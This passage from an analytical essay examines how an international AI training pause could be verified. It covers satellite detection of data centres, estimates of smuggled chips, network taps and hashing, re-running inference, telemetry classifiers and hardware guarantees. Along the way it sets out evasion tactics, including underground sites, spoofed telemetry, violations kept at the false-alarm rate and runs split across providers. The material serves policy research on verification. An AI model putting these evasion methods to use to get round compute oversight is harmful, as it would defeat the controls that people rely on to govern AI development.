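Cooling equipment also reveals the largest sites. In *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing, describes estimating a site's capacity by comparing images of its chillers with building permits and hardware specifications. This works very well for companies that apply for permits, but a secret military site is unlikely to have any.

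Satellites detect data centres by their heat, so the detection limit in H100-equivalents will rise as chips become more efficient. Colossus 2, a data centre in Memphis, draws 946 megawatts and has about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. At that ratio, a 10-megawatt site already holds nearly 12,000. Chips that did twice as much work per watt would double that number without producing more heat.

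This blind spot matters more when the ceiling on training runs is low. *How to Catch a GPU* lists the ceilings in four proposals: $10^{24}$ FLOP in the MIRI draft, $10^{25}$ in the plan for a Compute Pause Button, and $10^{27}$ in two others. At 40% of peak speed, 10,000 H100s would pass the first ceiling in three days and the second in a month, but the third only after eight years. Governments could therefore rely heavily on satellites to enforce a ceiling of $10^{27}$, but to enforce the MIRI draft they would have to find nearly all the chips some other way.

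### Counting smuggled chips

Smuggling is the best-documented case of AI chips escaping official control. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers took between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, in violation of American export controls. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's AI computing and 3% of the world's.

Every smuggled chip has to leave a legitimate supply chain and then reach a user in China, so Epoch estimated the flow at both ends. For the supply-chain estimate, it collected indictments and news investigations from 2024 and 2025, which describe nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents as diverted or missing. Two cases account for almost 90% of these. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, a server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips through a front company. The other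 concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud provider that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, although Nvidia counted the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Courts have not yet ruled on most of the allegations Epoch collected, and its model allows for none of Megaspeed's missing chips having reached China.

Epoch then had to guess how much of the smuggling had been detected by reporters and investigators. It assumed about 25%, a figure influenced by detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%), but allowed for anything from 10% to 80%. After discounts for false allegations and chips that never arrived, this method gives a median of 530,000.

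For the second estimate, Epoch multiplied the number of vendors in China by the number of chips each might sell. Newspaper reporters found between 70 and 100 vendors in 2024. Epoch assumed that a vendor usually sold between 200 and 12,000 chips a year, and that vendors handled about 82% of the trade, with the rest going through users' own schemes. The median was 700,000, with an upper end of 2.3 million. Epoch averaged the two sets of simulations to get the headline figure.

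The rough agreement between the two methods is reassuring, but sales per vendor span a sixtyfold range, so the estimates were likely to overlap anyway. The methods also share some evidence, because a few cases are used in both.

Other estimates don't add much independent support. The Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, estimated that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips in 2024, with a median of about 140,000 (CNAS, 2025). Epoch adapted its vendor calculation from that work, and ChinaTalk started from the same figure to reach its two-year total. ChinaTalk's total of 378,000 chips is fairly close to Epoch's 466,000, given the uncertainty. The gap is wider in H100-equivalents, at 452,000 against 663,000, because Epoch assumes that more of the chips were recent models.

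### From missing chips to a working cluster

Chips smuggled into China past American export controls aren't necessarily hidden from the Chinese government or from foreign spies. Selling them within China is legal, and vendors advertised them on online marketplaces. One vendor told a reporter that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time. If China joined a pause and meant to comply, its officials could probably find many of the buyers by asking the vendors.

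If China meant to cheat, it would have to gather the smuggled chips from their owners and install them somewhere with enough power and cooling, without anyone noticing or talking. Half a million chips scattered across hundreds of companies are much less dangerous than 50,000 in a working cluster. But a government could also equip a secret site with chips it had bought legally or made at home, which Epoch's estimate leaves out. Hidden capacity could therefore be smaller or larger than the smuggling figure.

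The AI Futures Project's analysis of covert projects, a supplement to Plan A, gives a median estimate that a competent Chinese project could divert about 0.5% of the world's computing. One of the plan's authors thinks the figure for an American project would be similar, though the group has studied that case less closely.

The estimate depends on how concentrated AI computing is. About 99% of it is in data centres large enough to declare, according to Rodriguez and Cox, and the group expects a search to find 98.5% of existing chips. That leaves 1% to 1.5% of the total to cover smugglers, small owners, honest mistakes and every government that might want to cheat. A single project would need a third to a half of that to reach 0.5% of the total, which seems a high share unless it also took chips from declared sites.

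The number of chips in a 0.5% share depends heavily on the date. Epoch's percentages imply that the world had about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so 0.5% would have been 110,000, one sixth of Epoch's median estimate for smuggling. In Plan A's story, the world has 200 million at the start of 2029, so 0.5% would be a million, twice as many as the story's covert project has. If the share that a government can divert stays roughly constant, the potential hidden cluster grows with each year that governments delay tracking new chips.

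*How to Catch a GPU* uses sales to address the same question. Of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips made so far, public information links 15.7 million to the company that owns them. Another 1.1 million are in China, and the remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Investigators could probably trace many of these, which would leave on the order of a million chips unaccounted for. The paper treats this as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. The bound is very cautious because it assumes that one government owns every untraced chip.

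It is also easier to find out who owns a chip than where it is. Epoch has traced only 15% of the world's frontier chips to specific buildings, although it looked only for very large sites and relied on public sources.

For a pause starting now, 100,000 hidden H100-equivalents seems a reasonable worst case to plan for. It is close to the AI Futures Project's share of the 2025 stock, and a much larger site would be hard to conceal. A hidden cluster of 10,000 is much more likely, because its owner would have to hide only one small building and a tenth as many chips.

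### What each kind of search can see

Wasil and colleagues sort ten ways of checking compliance with an AI agreement by how much help they need from the suspected country. Some need little or none, and arms-control specialists call these methods national technical means. Others need the country's permission, and the rest need special rules for the chips.

Sales records are the natural place to start because they already exist and cover most chips. But investigators relying on them lose track of a chip when the first buyer resells it or lies about where it is going. Customs records have a similar weakness, since they show only what the importer declared. Investigators learn more by comparing two sets of records. Comparing Megaspeed's imports with Nvidia's count, for example, showed that about 50,000 chips were missing, but not where they had gone.

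Suppliers sometimes see more than officials do. In one of Epoch's cases, a broker's order of 2,400 chips for a Chinese appliance company was large enough to trigger a mandatory on-site inspection by Nvidia. Epoch still lists the order among its smuggling cases, so supplier inspections aren't a strong safeguard. Makers of chillers, transformers and generators could also report unusual orders, but they sell the same equipment to factories and hospitals.

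Satellites can photograph a site without anyone's permission, and infrared images show its heat but not what is producing it. An owner can defeat satellite imaging with the disguises described earlier, such as building underground. Aircraft and drones take sharper pictures from more angles, but only of the outside of a building, and a state can close its airspace to them.

Electricity records help reveal hidden computing because AI chips run day and night, whereas most commercial buildings use much less power when people go home. A site with 100,000 H100s draws between 100 and 130 megawatts, which any grid operator would notice. However, smelters, paper mills, chemical works and cryptocurrency mines also draw power steadily. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines, with a combined capacity of about 10,000 megawatts.

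The number of places to check grows quickly as the hidden site gets smaller. *How to Catch a GPU* cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, probably an undercount because it misses some Chinese and company-owned sites. A hundred inspection teams, each visiting one site a day, could cover 1,325 sites in two weeks. There may be as many as 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, which would take the same teams ten months. These figures include only buildings labelled as data centres, and a violator would probably call its site something else.

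Intercepted communications are of limited use because the heaviest traffic in a training run stays inside the building. Sensors in the ground can pick up vibration from cooling equipment, even from an underground site, but somebody has to place them nearby, so they work well for confirming a suspicion about a particular site but poorly for searching a whole country.

People can reveal what images can't show, including what a site is for and who ordered it. But whistleblowers and informants choose when to come forward, and a small site employs fewer people who might. Challenge inspections are the most direct way to resolve doubts about a particular building, but the host can delay or refuse them, and an inspector who arrives a week late may find an empty hall. Other governments would still learn something from a refusal.

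| Method | Does it need the suspected state's consent? | Would it help in an eight-week pause? |
|---|---|---|
| Chip sales and customs records | Not for imported chips, if the exporting country has the records; yes for chips made at home | Yes, if officials have already collected the records |
| Satellite and infrared images | No | Yes, for sites above about 10 megawatts |
| Aircraft and drones | Yes, to use its airspace | Mostly in a government's own country |
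| Electricity records | Yes, unless spies obtain them | Yes at home, probably not abroad |
| Equipment suppliers | Only for suppliers on its territory | Rarely, since orders come months before a site opens |
| Intercepted communications and ground sensors | No, but agents must get the sensors close | Only to confirm an existing suspicion |
| Whistleblowers and informants | No, though the state can punish them | Only by luck |
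| Challenge inspections | Yes | Only if both sides have already agreed on procedures |

Consent is mostly not a problem when a government checks its own companies. An eight-week pause between states would depend almost entirely on searches that intelligence agencies had already done.

Combining detection methods helps against a careless violator. If satellites and electricity records each had a 50% chance of missing a site, and their errors were unrelated, both would miss it only 25% of the time. Against a careful violator the errors are related, since someone who builds underground to avoid satellites is likely to install a private generator to stay out of electricity records. The harder a government tries to hide a site, the less its rivals gain by adding another sensor, and the more they depend on people who know about the site.

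### Many small sites

A violator could also spread its chips across many small sites, none of which would look unusual. The MIRI draft forbids training across such a network, but the owner of a single site could deny being part of anything larger. Inspectors would have trouble proving otherwise.

To make this harder, MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) amends the threshold for registering chips. The draft originally required owners to register clusters with more computing power than 16 H100s. The amendment would also require them to register any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s. A violator could then keep fewer chips at each unregistered site. MIRI claims the amendment would nearly double the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model this way and require five times as many sites.

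These figures are uncertain because they come from a simulation that extrapolates from published experiments to much larger networks than anyone has tried. The post appeared in April 2026, ahead of the full research report. The amendment would also burden honest owners of high-memory chips, some of whom would have to register smaller collections than before.

Doubling the cost wouldn't necessarily deter a government. If it was willing to spend $400 million on chips, it might well spend $800 million. Having to run five times as many sites is probably the greater obstacle, because MIRI expects such a network to need tens of thousands of them, with technicians visiting each one. Suppose that 1,000 technicians know enough to expose the project, and that each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing so in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does is

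$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 63\%$$

With 100 technicians, the odds would be about 10%. These numbers are invented, and a state could lower the odds by watching its staff closely or telling most of them a cover story. Still, scattering the chips makes physical detection less likely but a leak by staff more likely.

According to Astral Codex Ten, the largest successful training run over many sites so far reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, and it used proper AI chips. Plan A estimates that a violator without such chips would need 5–10% of all the phones and computers in the world to train one frontier model. A secret network would therefore need thousands of AI chips, and most of the protection comes from locating those chips at the start. If the first census missed 100,000 chips, the memory limit would make them less convenient to use but wouldn't help anyone find them.

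### How long a secret lasts

Epoch's work offers a rough way to estimate the monthly chance of discovery, which the previous section had to invent. Suppose that the average smuggled chip had been in China for about a year when Epoch counted the known cases. If investigators had detected 25% of the smuggling by then, their monthly chance was

$$1 - 0.75^{1/12} \approx 2.4\%$$

Epoch's lowest detection rate, 10%, gives a 0.9% chance of detection each month, and its highest, 80%, gives 13%. These monthly chances span all the rates in the previous section's tables. A project would probably stay secret for five years at the lowest rate and be discovered within six months at the highest.

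Even this range may not apply to a secret data centre. Epoch chose the 25% partly by analogy with financial crime, where investigators who catch a repeat offender can find earlier offences in the accounts. Smugglers also have to deal with brokers and customers, any of whom might talk to a reporter. A government project has no customers and can keep its suppliers quiet, but it has to stay in one place and use a lot of power.

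Officials may also know more than is public. Epoch notes that the US Commerce Department stopped Supermicro's shipments to the front company long before prosecutors made their allegations public. An estimate based on public cases would count such a scheme as undetected in the meantime.

A hidden cluster also becomes less useful over time. If governments track every new chip from the factory, the violator can't replace chips that fail, and inspectors only have to find the chips that existed when the agreement began. *How to Catch a GPU* argues that the search would then be a one-time task at the start.

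That is true only if the size of cluster that matters stays the same. Suppose a dangerous training run needs 100,000 H100s today, a cluster that satellites have a fair chance of finding. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, the same run will need only 10,000 after about two years, which is at the edge of what satellites can detect. If methods improve only tenfold in a decade, the same drop will take ten years. Inspectors who had ruled out every large site at the start would have to search again for smaller ones, with more buildings to check each time.

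### Tests that would narrow the range

An audit of chips would be a good first test. Chipmakers could draw 3,000 serial numbers at random from their sales records, and inspectors could ask each owner to show the chip within two days. If owners couldn't produce 30 of them, about 1% of the stock would be missing, with a 95% confidence range of roughly 0.7% to 1.4%. In a stock of 20 million, that would be between 140,000 and 280,000 missing chips.

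Investigators would then trace the 30 missing chips. Some owners will have scrapped theirs or sold them to a small company that kept poor records. If this explained most of the cases, a large hidden cluster would seem less likely. But a hidden cluster of 100,000 chips would account for about 15 of the 3,000 in the sample. Several missing chips from the same few shipments would be a strong lead. The audit would cost little and wouldn't need a treaty in countries willing to take part. Auditing chips inside China, or chips that China makes itself, would need Beijing's agreement.

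The satellite limit needs a separate test. Researchers could run Clymer's program, or a better one, on several hundred sites between 1 and 20 megawatts, with data centres mixed in among cold stores, hospitals and small factories, without telling the analysts which were which. If the sample included 30 data centres of about 5 megawatts and the program found them all, researchers could be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about one in ten of that size. They would also have to report how many hospitals it flagged by mistake, because inspectors would have to visit every one.

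Neither test would show how well a determined government can hide computing. Measuring that would require the search trial suggested in the previous section, held in a friendly country, with searchers who had neither its electricity records nor permission to enter. Intelligence agencies may already have run a similar trial, but they would be reluctant to publish the result because it would show violators which disguises work.

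## Can inspectors tell forbidden training from permitted work?

Inspectors who had found every large data centre in a country would still need to know what the chips inside were doing. Most pause designs let declared sites keep serving customers, and chips used to run models for customers during the day could train a new model at night. Inspectors would have to establish both that the chips did the permitted work and that they did nothing else.

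*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), treats confirming declared work and ruling out undeclared work as separate problems. An operator might prove that it answered ten million customer requests, but if those requests took up only half the chips' time, the other half could have gone into training. Inspectors also can't read everything, because the traffic contains customers' conversations and the operator's trade secrets.

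### Recording what goes in and out

An operator that writes its own log can leave out the forbidden jobs. Naci Cankaya, a researcher at MIRI, proposes recording the chips' network traffic instead. In his draft design, *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* (2026), inspectors would put a few hundred chips into a sealed unit and fit a network tap to the cables that connect it to the outside. Stock exchanges already use taps to keep timed records of trading.

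The tap turns each batch of data into a hash, a short string that works like a fingerprint. Any change to the data would change the hash, but nobody can work back from the hash to the data. The inspectors receive only the hashes, while the operator keeps the data and a list of what each part was, such as a customer's question or a file download.

Later, the inspectors pick some of the hashes and ask for the data behind them. The operator feeds this data into a sealed computer room on its own site, where machines compare it with the hashes. If the operator has deleted or altered any of it, the data will be missing or won't match. The inspectors receive the verdict without seeing the data.

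The hashes commit the operator to one account of what entered and left the unit, and roughly when, but they don't show what the chips did in between. They reveal almost nothing about trade secrets, as long as the tap sends out nothing else. To check this, the operator receives a copy of the tap's output and recomputes the hashes. The operator also passes the output through its own equipment before it leaves the site, in case somebody has built the tap to leak data through tiny changes in timing.

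This duplication is necessary because neither government could trust the other's chips. Researchers have sabotaged a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of its silicon, which is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) specify a gateway that needs no processor trusted by both sides. They expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. The gateway is still a design, and engineers are investigating whether they can reliably tap the fastest optical cables. An operator might also try to send data past the taps by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya and colleagues propose jamming or filtering these channels so that very little data can get through.

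### Re-running a random sample

The machines in the sealed room would also repeat some of the recorded jobs. If the operator says an approved model answered a customer's question, the machines would give that model the same question and compare its answer with the recorded one. A match shows that the approved model could have produced the recorded answer. If the answers differ, the operator may have been running something else.

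Inspectors don't need to repeat many jobs. If 1% of them are forbidden and inspectors re-run 300 at random, the chance of catching at least one is

$$1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 95\%$$

This is true whether the site ran a million jobs or a trillion. But a more careful cheat is harder to catch. If only 0.1% of jobs are forbidden, 300 checks have a 26% chance of finding one, and inspectors need 3,000 checks to get back to 95%. At 300 checks a day, that would take ten days, which is fast enough even for an eight-week pause.

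The calculation assumes that every forbidden job is in the record and that re-running always exposes it. If re-running exposed only half of the forbidden jobs checked, 300 checks would have a 78% chance of catching a site where 1% of jobs were forbidden. The calculation also assumes no false alarms. If one honest job in 1,000 failed the check because of a technical fault, inspectors running 3,000 checks would expect three failures at an honest site and about six at a site where 0.1% of jobs were forbidden. But an honest site would also produce six or more failures about one time in twelve, so six failures would be weak evidence of cheating.

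A reader of Cankaya's draft raised the problem that a patient cheat could keep its violations down to the usual level of false alarms, and inspectors would learn to ignore them. Cankaya accepts that the two sides would need an agreed procedure for investigating mismatches, but his draft leaves most of that procedure open.

### Why the same question gets different answers

Mismatches are common even without cheating because chips round numbers as they add them up, so the total depends slightly on the order of the additions. That order can change with how many requests the chip is handling at once. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a model given the same input 1,000 times produced 80 different outputs, even with random word choice turned off.

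Karvonen and colleagues deal with this by measuring how far the answers differ. The operator and the checker use the same random seed, the number that determines the model's random choices. In their experiments, over 98% of tokens (words or parts of words) then matched exactly, and most of the others were near misses. They could detect within 300 tokens that the model had been swapped for a version with heavily compressed weights. Checking also takes less computing time than the original work, because a model processes a finished answer three to five times as fast as it generates one.

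Smaller changes were harder to detect. When the honest results came from a mixture of chip types, the researchers struggled to notice a slight increase in the randomness of one model's word choices. This could matter for a pause, because a model that somebody is secretly improving may differ less from the approved model than a compressed copy does.

Any tolerated mismatch also gives a cheat somewhere to hide data. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) therefore tried to reproduce results exactly. He found that a model gave identical results, down to the last bit, when rerun with the same type of chip, software, number format, division of the model among chips, and number of requests processed together. Only the last of these changes from moment to moment, so an operator could record it with almost no overhead. The exceptions were some programs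 for compressed models, which add numbers in an unpredictable order.

The checker doesn't need the same chips as the operator. Cankaya wrote software for ordinary processors that reproduced the calculations of several types of Nvidia chip, and tested it on a complete pass through a model with 4 billion parameters. That model is tiny compared with frontier models, and he hasn't tried to make the software fast. But if checkers could re-run calculations exactly, an operator would have very few innocent explanations for a mismatch.

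These experiments cover inference. The reader who raised the false-alarm problem also doubted that anyone could re-run training exactly, because every part of a developer's software would have to behave predictably and any update might change that. Cankaya pointed out that developers have their own reason to want predictable software, which is that it makes training more stable. He would still start with inference and audit finished models until methods for checking training are ready.

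*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes checking training by dividing a run into blocks and recording hashes at the start and end of each. A checker can then repeat any single block inside a protected area of a chip and compare the results, allowing for some rounding error. The method is meant for customers of an AI company, who can accept a chipmaker's assurance that the protected area is secure, but two rival governments probably couldn't accept that assurance.

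Re-running creates a large secrecy risk because the model's weights and the customers' data have to enter the sealed room. A leak would be disastrous for the operator, so Cankaya proposes cutting the room off from every network and having machines trusted by different parties compare their results before anything leaves.

A zero-knowledge proof would avoid the problem by letting the operator prove mathematically that it ran a particular model without showing the weights to anyone. One existing system takes 803 seconds on a single chip to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model. Cankaya estimates that 100 chips in a fleet of 200,000 could produce about 11,000 such proofs a day. If all of them passed, inspectors could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of requests broke the rules.

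Karvonen and colleagues think these proofs are impractical, and cite an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer would take 18 days. The estimates differ because theirs assumes a separate proof for every token, whereas Cankaya would prove the finished answer in one pass. His approach seems reasonable for checking work after it is done, but frontier models are much larger, and nobody has yet included a chip's exact rounding in such a proof.

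### Accounting for the rest of the chips' time

Once inspectors know that the recorded jobs are genuine, they can add up the computing those jobs needed and compare it with what the site could have done. Any gap is room for hidden training. Suppose a site has 10,000 H100s and the recorded jobs account for 95% of its capacity. The remaining 5% is equal to 500 chips. At 40% of peak speed, these could do

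$$500 \times (9.9\times10^{14}) \times 0.4 \times (4.8\times10^{6}) \approx 10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}$$

in an eight-week pause, which is the ceiling in the MIRI draft. A site with 100,000 chips could do ten times as much in the same gap.

Capacity is hard to measure, though, because a chip that serves customers all day still leaves most of its arithmetic throughput unused. Baker and colleagues say that estimating how much work a cluster should be able to do is an unsolved research problem.

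Inspectors could also check memory, because a hidden model has to be stored somewhere. They would fill a machine's spare memory with random data and then ask for pieces of it at unpredictable moments. A machine that had deleted some of the data to make room for a model would have to fetch it from elsewhere. According to Cankaya's overview, reading from local memory takes up to about 200 billionths of a second, while fetching data from another server takes at least five times as long. He doesn't know of anyone who has demonstrated such a timing test between servers in a data centre.

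### Power draw and other outward signs

Inspection would be much simpler if inspectors could recognise training without examining jobs. Nvidia chips already report their temperature, power draw, memory use and other readings. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) describes a classifier that uses nine of these readings, taken once a second. It needs no access to code, weights or data, and taking the readings doesn't measurably slow the chip. A more detailed tool in an earlier proposal added at least 1,200% to the running time.

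When operators weren't trying to hide anything, the classifier recognised training correctly about 98% of the time. The paper presents this result as a minimum that inspectors could improve on with more data. But the operator's own software reports the readings, so a dishonest operator could replace them with readings recorded during a week of permitted work. Inspectors could avoid this by installing their own sensors, although some disguised runs defeated the power tests described earlier.

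*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of 20 hardware mechanisms, reports 95% accuracy for classifiers in cooperative data centres. Ansari found no systematic tests against operators who disguise their work. Even 95% accuracy would produce many false alarms. Suppose that 100 jobs out of 10,000 are training and the classifier gets 5% of each kind wrong. It would correctly flag 95 training jobs and wrongly flag 495 others, so only about one flag in six would be right.

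Classification is therefore best used to decide which jobs to examine more closely. It reveals few trade secrets at this level of detail. However, researchers have worked out a model's architecture from a chip's electromagnetic emissions, so an operator might object to more sensitive equipment.

### Slower connections between chips

Inspectors could make training impractical instead of trying to recognise it. Chips that train a model together exchange far more data than chips that serve customers, which mostly exchange text. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests letting groups of, say, 128 chips communicate quickly among themselves but only slowly with anything outside the group.

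Training moves far more data than permitted work does. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* estimates that text arrives at a rack of about 100 H100s at 20 kilobytes a second, and suggests a limit of 100 kilobytes a second. Training requires the chips to share their gradients, the corrections to the model's weights. A 10-gigabyte set of gradients would take about 28 hours to pass through such a limit, so a training run that needed 1,000 exchanges in sequence would take more than three years.

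Inspectors would have to visit the site and guard the cables, but they wouldn't learn anything about the models or the customers. According to the essay, governments could probably install these limits securely with a year's preparation. The limits prove only that large amounts of data didn't move between groups of chips, and they become less effective as developers adopt the low-communication training methods described earlier.

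### The problem of reinforcement learning

Communication limits are weakest against reinforcement learning. Most of its computing is inference, which needs little communication, so a developer could run the inference on declared chips and update the weights on a small hidden cluster. The essay concludes that communication limits and current prototypes for re-running would hardly slow such a developer.

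It proposes three countermeasures, any one of which would probably be enough against today's methods:

- Inspectors could account for more than 95% of the computing or memory at declared sites. The developer could then use so little of it that the declared chips would add hardly anything to the hidden ones.
- They could wipe the chips' memory every few minutes. Reinforcement learning keeps changing the model, and a developer with slow connections couldn't reload the latest version in time.
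- They could re-run outputs so accurately that less than 0.01% of the traffic was unexplained, which would leave almost no way to get the attempts out. Prototypes at the time of the essay left about 1%.

Frequent wiping looks the least practical. According to the essay, inspectors would have to erase more than 99.99% of the memory to be sure of removing a small model. In his overview, Cankaya expects filling the fast memory of one sealed unit to take tens of minutes, so nobody could do it every few minutes. More accurate re-running seems the most promising, because his experiments have already shown exact matches on small models.

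When the essay first appeared, its author was unsure whether any of these measures could be ready at short notice. In a later note, the author was more hopeful and expected prototypes of some of them within a few months. The author thought developers would need at least a year to get around them, unless AI systems were doing much of the research. In that case, they might quickly invent training methods that need hardly any communication.

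### Reports signed by the chip

A chip could also report on its own work. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes adding a secure "guarantee processor" to the chip, which issues receipts for the computations it observes. The processor combines the receipts into a general statement, such as that a job stayed under a FLOP limit, and signs it with a secret key. Inspectors see the statement and the signature, but none of the details of the job.

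In principle this gives the most assurance for the least disclosure, but inspectors have to trust the processor. An operator who extracts the key can sign anything, and a government may suspect that the factory built in a flaw. The receipts also don't cover computing done elsewhere, so somebody could do part of the work on other machines and bring in the results as supposed training data. The proposal leaves this problem unsolved.

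Ansari compares three ways to build such a meter. Designers could scatter 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, using less than 1% of its area. They could put one guarantee processor in a tamper-proof case beside the chip. The cheapest option is to adapt the counters already in H100s, but Nvidia designed these to help engineers find faults, and they would be the easiest to cheat. None of the three has a working prototype that Ansari considers ready for a treaty.

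### How soon could any of this be ready?

Baker and colleagues group the methods into six layers. One is built into the chips, and two use separate devices (network taps, and sensors that measure things like power). The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies. They drew on existing research and 18 interviews with experts, and considered violations that use thousands of chips for several months. They argue that each layer, if fully developed, could verify an agreement on its own, so a violator would have to defeat all six.

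The technical layers may be less independent than this suggests. The taps and the sensors both rely on trusted machines to analyse what they record, so a flaw in those machines could affect both. Baker and colleagues also expect that cheats could get around all three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. The human layers could start much sooner, but how well they work depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are.

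Harack, Trager and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford report. Governments couldn't verify rules about computing in data centres today, but probably could after five years of serious effort. They would need to install specialised monitoring hardware in data centres and build a shared data centre that both sides had checked, where machines could analyse secret material.

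Harack and colleagues deliberately assumed a hard case, in which developers could train models across many sites with little loss of efficiency, algorithms would improve quickly, and inspections would have to cover secret military work. They are optimistic even in this case, but their optimism depends on engineering that nobody has finished. Their paper is also not entirely independent of the RAND paper, since Miles Brundage is an author of both.

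Ansari rates each mechanism on a four-point scale from deployable to speculative, and finds that the ones a treaty would need most are the least developed. He cites an estimate that meters built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to reach enough chips. After those five and a half to eight years, chip factories may be less concentrated and harder to control.

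These estimates conflict less than they appear to, because much of the delay Ansari estimates comes from waiting for new chips to replace old ones. Devices that inspectors can attach to existing chips avoid that wait.

| Method | Shown by experiment | Still a design argument | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network taps and hashes | Taps and hashing work separately in other industries | That the whole system resists a hostile state | A few months for a demonstration device |
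| Re-running inference | Close matches on several models, exact ones on small models | That a sealed room could do this without leaking secrets | Probably a year |
| Classifying work by its readings | 95–98% accuracy with honest operators | That it would work against disguises in general | Usable now with cooperative operators |
| Communication limits | Ordinary training needs far more data than serving text | That they would slow reinforcement learning | A year |
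| Guarantee processor added to existing chips | Little so far | That it resists tampering and counts all the computing | Under two years to design and test |
| Meters built into new chips | Little so far | Almost everything a treaty would need | 5.5 to 8 years |

The under-two-year estimate comes from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, which also points out that inspectors can make up for missing technology with more access. For example, an inspector allowed to read an operator's code for a few days can learn the power-use patterns of legitimate jobs. Governments in a hurry would probably have to accept more of this intrusion.

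### Runs split across cloud providers

A developer can keep each job within the rules and still break them overall. It might train a model for a month with one cloud provider, save the weights, and continue with another. It might also run several jobs at once and share updates between them. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) compares this to splitting a large bank transfer into small ones to avoid a reporting rule.

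Seferis and Fist's method uses information that cloud providers mostly collect already. Providers first compare each job's total computing, its speed and how fast its chips can communicate with a threshold for each. A job that exceeds all three thresholds counts as training, and one that exceeds only one or two counts as possible training. The threshold for a single job's total computing has to be well below the legal limit. Seferis and Fist suggest $10^{24}$ FLOP for a limit of $10^{26}$.

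The providers then send these records to a central body, which adds up each customer's possible training jobs. It combines jobs that ran one after another, and jobs that ran at the same time and exchanged a lot of data. If the total is above the legal limit, inspectors investigate. Ten runs of $10^{25}$ FLOP would attract attention even though each was a tenth of the limit. Adding fake activity wouldn't help the developer, since it can't reduce the computing the real job needs.

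Seferis and Fist argue for the method step by step but report no experiments. The method assumes that fewer than ten providers can host frontier training, and that these providers know who their customers are and share records across borders. If a developer rented chips through several front companies, its computing use would not be added together unless the providers discovered that the companies were connected. Ansari also notes that customers can spread their work across different countries.

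Seferis and Fist acknowledge that the method would work least well when parallel jobs hardly need to communicate. In the experiments they cite, developers cut communication about 500-fold, but with only four servers of eight chips each. They think the remaining traffic in a frontier run would still be large and regular enough to recognise. A lower legal limit would also make forbidden training harder to identify. If governments adopted the MIRI ceiling of $10^{24}$ FLOP and kept the same hundredfold margin, providers would have to record every job above $10^{22}$, and many more of these would be legitimate.

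Network taps could help if all the sites are declared. A reader of Cankaya's draft suggested checking that the data leaving one data centre matches the data arriving at another. Cankaya thinks this would be expensive for training because of the volume of data, and would instead sample the cables between sites at random, so the operator couldn't predict which one inspectors would check.

### Proving when a model was trained

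The yearly schedule described earlier depends on knowing whether training began before 1 January. Release dates don't show this, and a company can change the dates on its own files.

Hashes can partly establish when a model was trained. One example rule in Cankaya's overview would require developers to send an independent body the hash of every checkpoint, a saved copy of the model partway through training. A hash that arrives on 1 March proves that the checkpoint existed by then, so hashes can stop a company from pretending that a model is older than it is. But the company may have had the checkpoint for months. A company that trained a model secretly in October could wait until January and then send the hashes one at a time, at a believable pace. The schedule has to stop companies from passing off older models as new in this way.

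The regulator could deal with this by publishing a random number on 1 January and requiring companies to use it to set a model's starting weights and the order of its training data. Nobody could have begun that exact run earlier. Inspectors would then re-run the beginning of the run and a random sample of later stretches to confirm that each checkpoint leads to the next. The arithmetic is the same as for customer requests, so re-running 300 stretches would give a 95% chance of finding a problem that affected 1% of the run.

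This would need reliable re-running of training, which is less advanced than re-running inference. It would also require detecting code and data designed to fool a partial re-run, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved problem. A company could also train a secret model in the autumn, then use it to write training data for the official one. The official run would pass every check and still benefit from the early start.

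Inspectors could catch some of this with records from the autumn. If they could use taps and re-runs to account for nearly all of a company's chip time between October and December, the company couldn't have trained a large model on those chips. But inspectors would have to install the equipment before October, and the records wouldn't cover chips the company had never declared.
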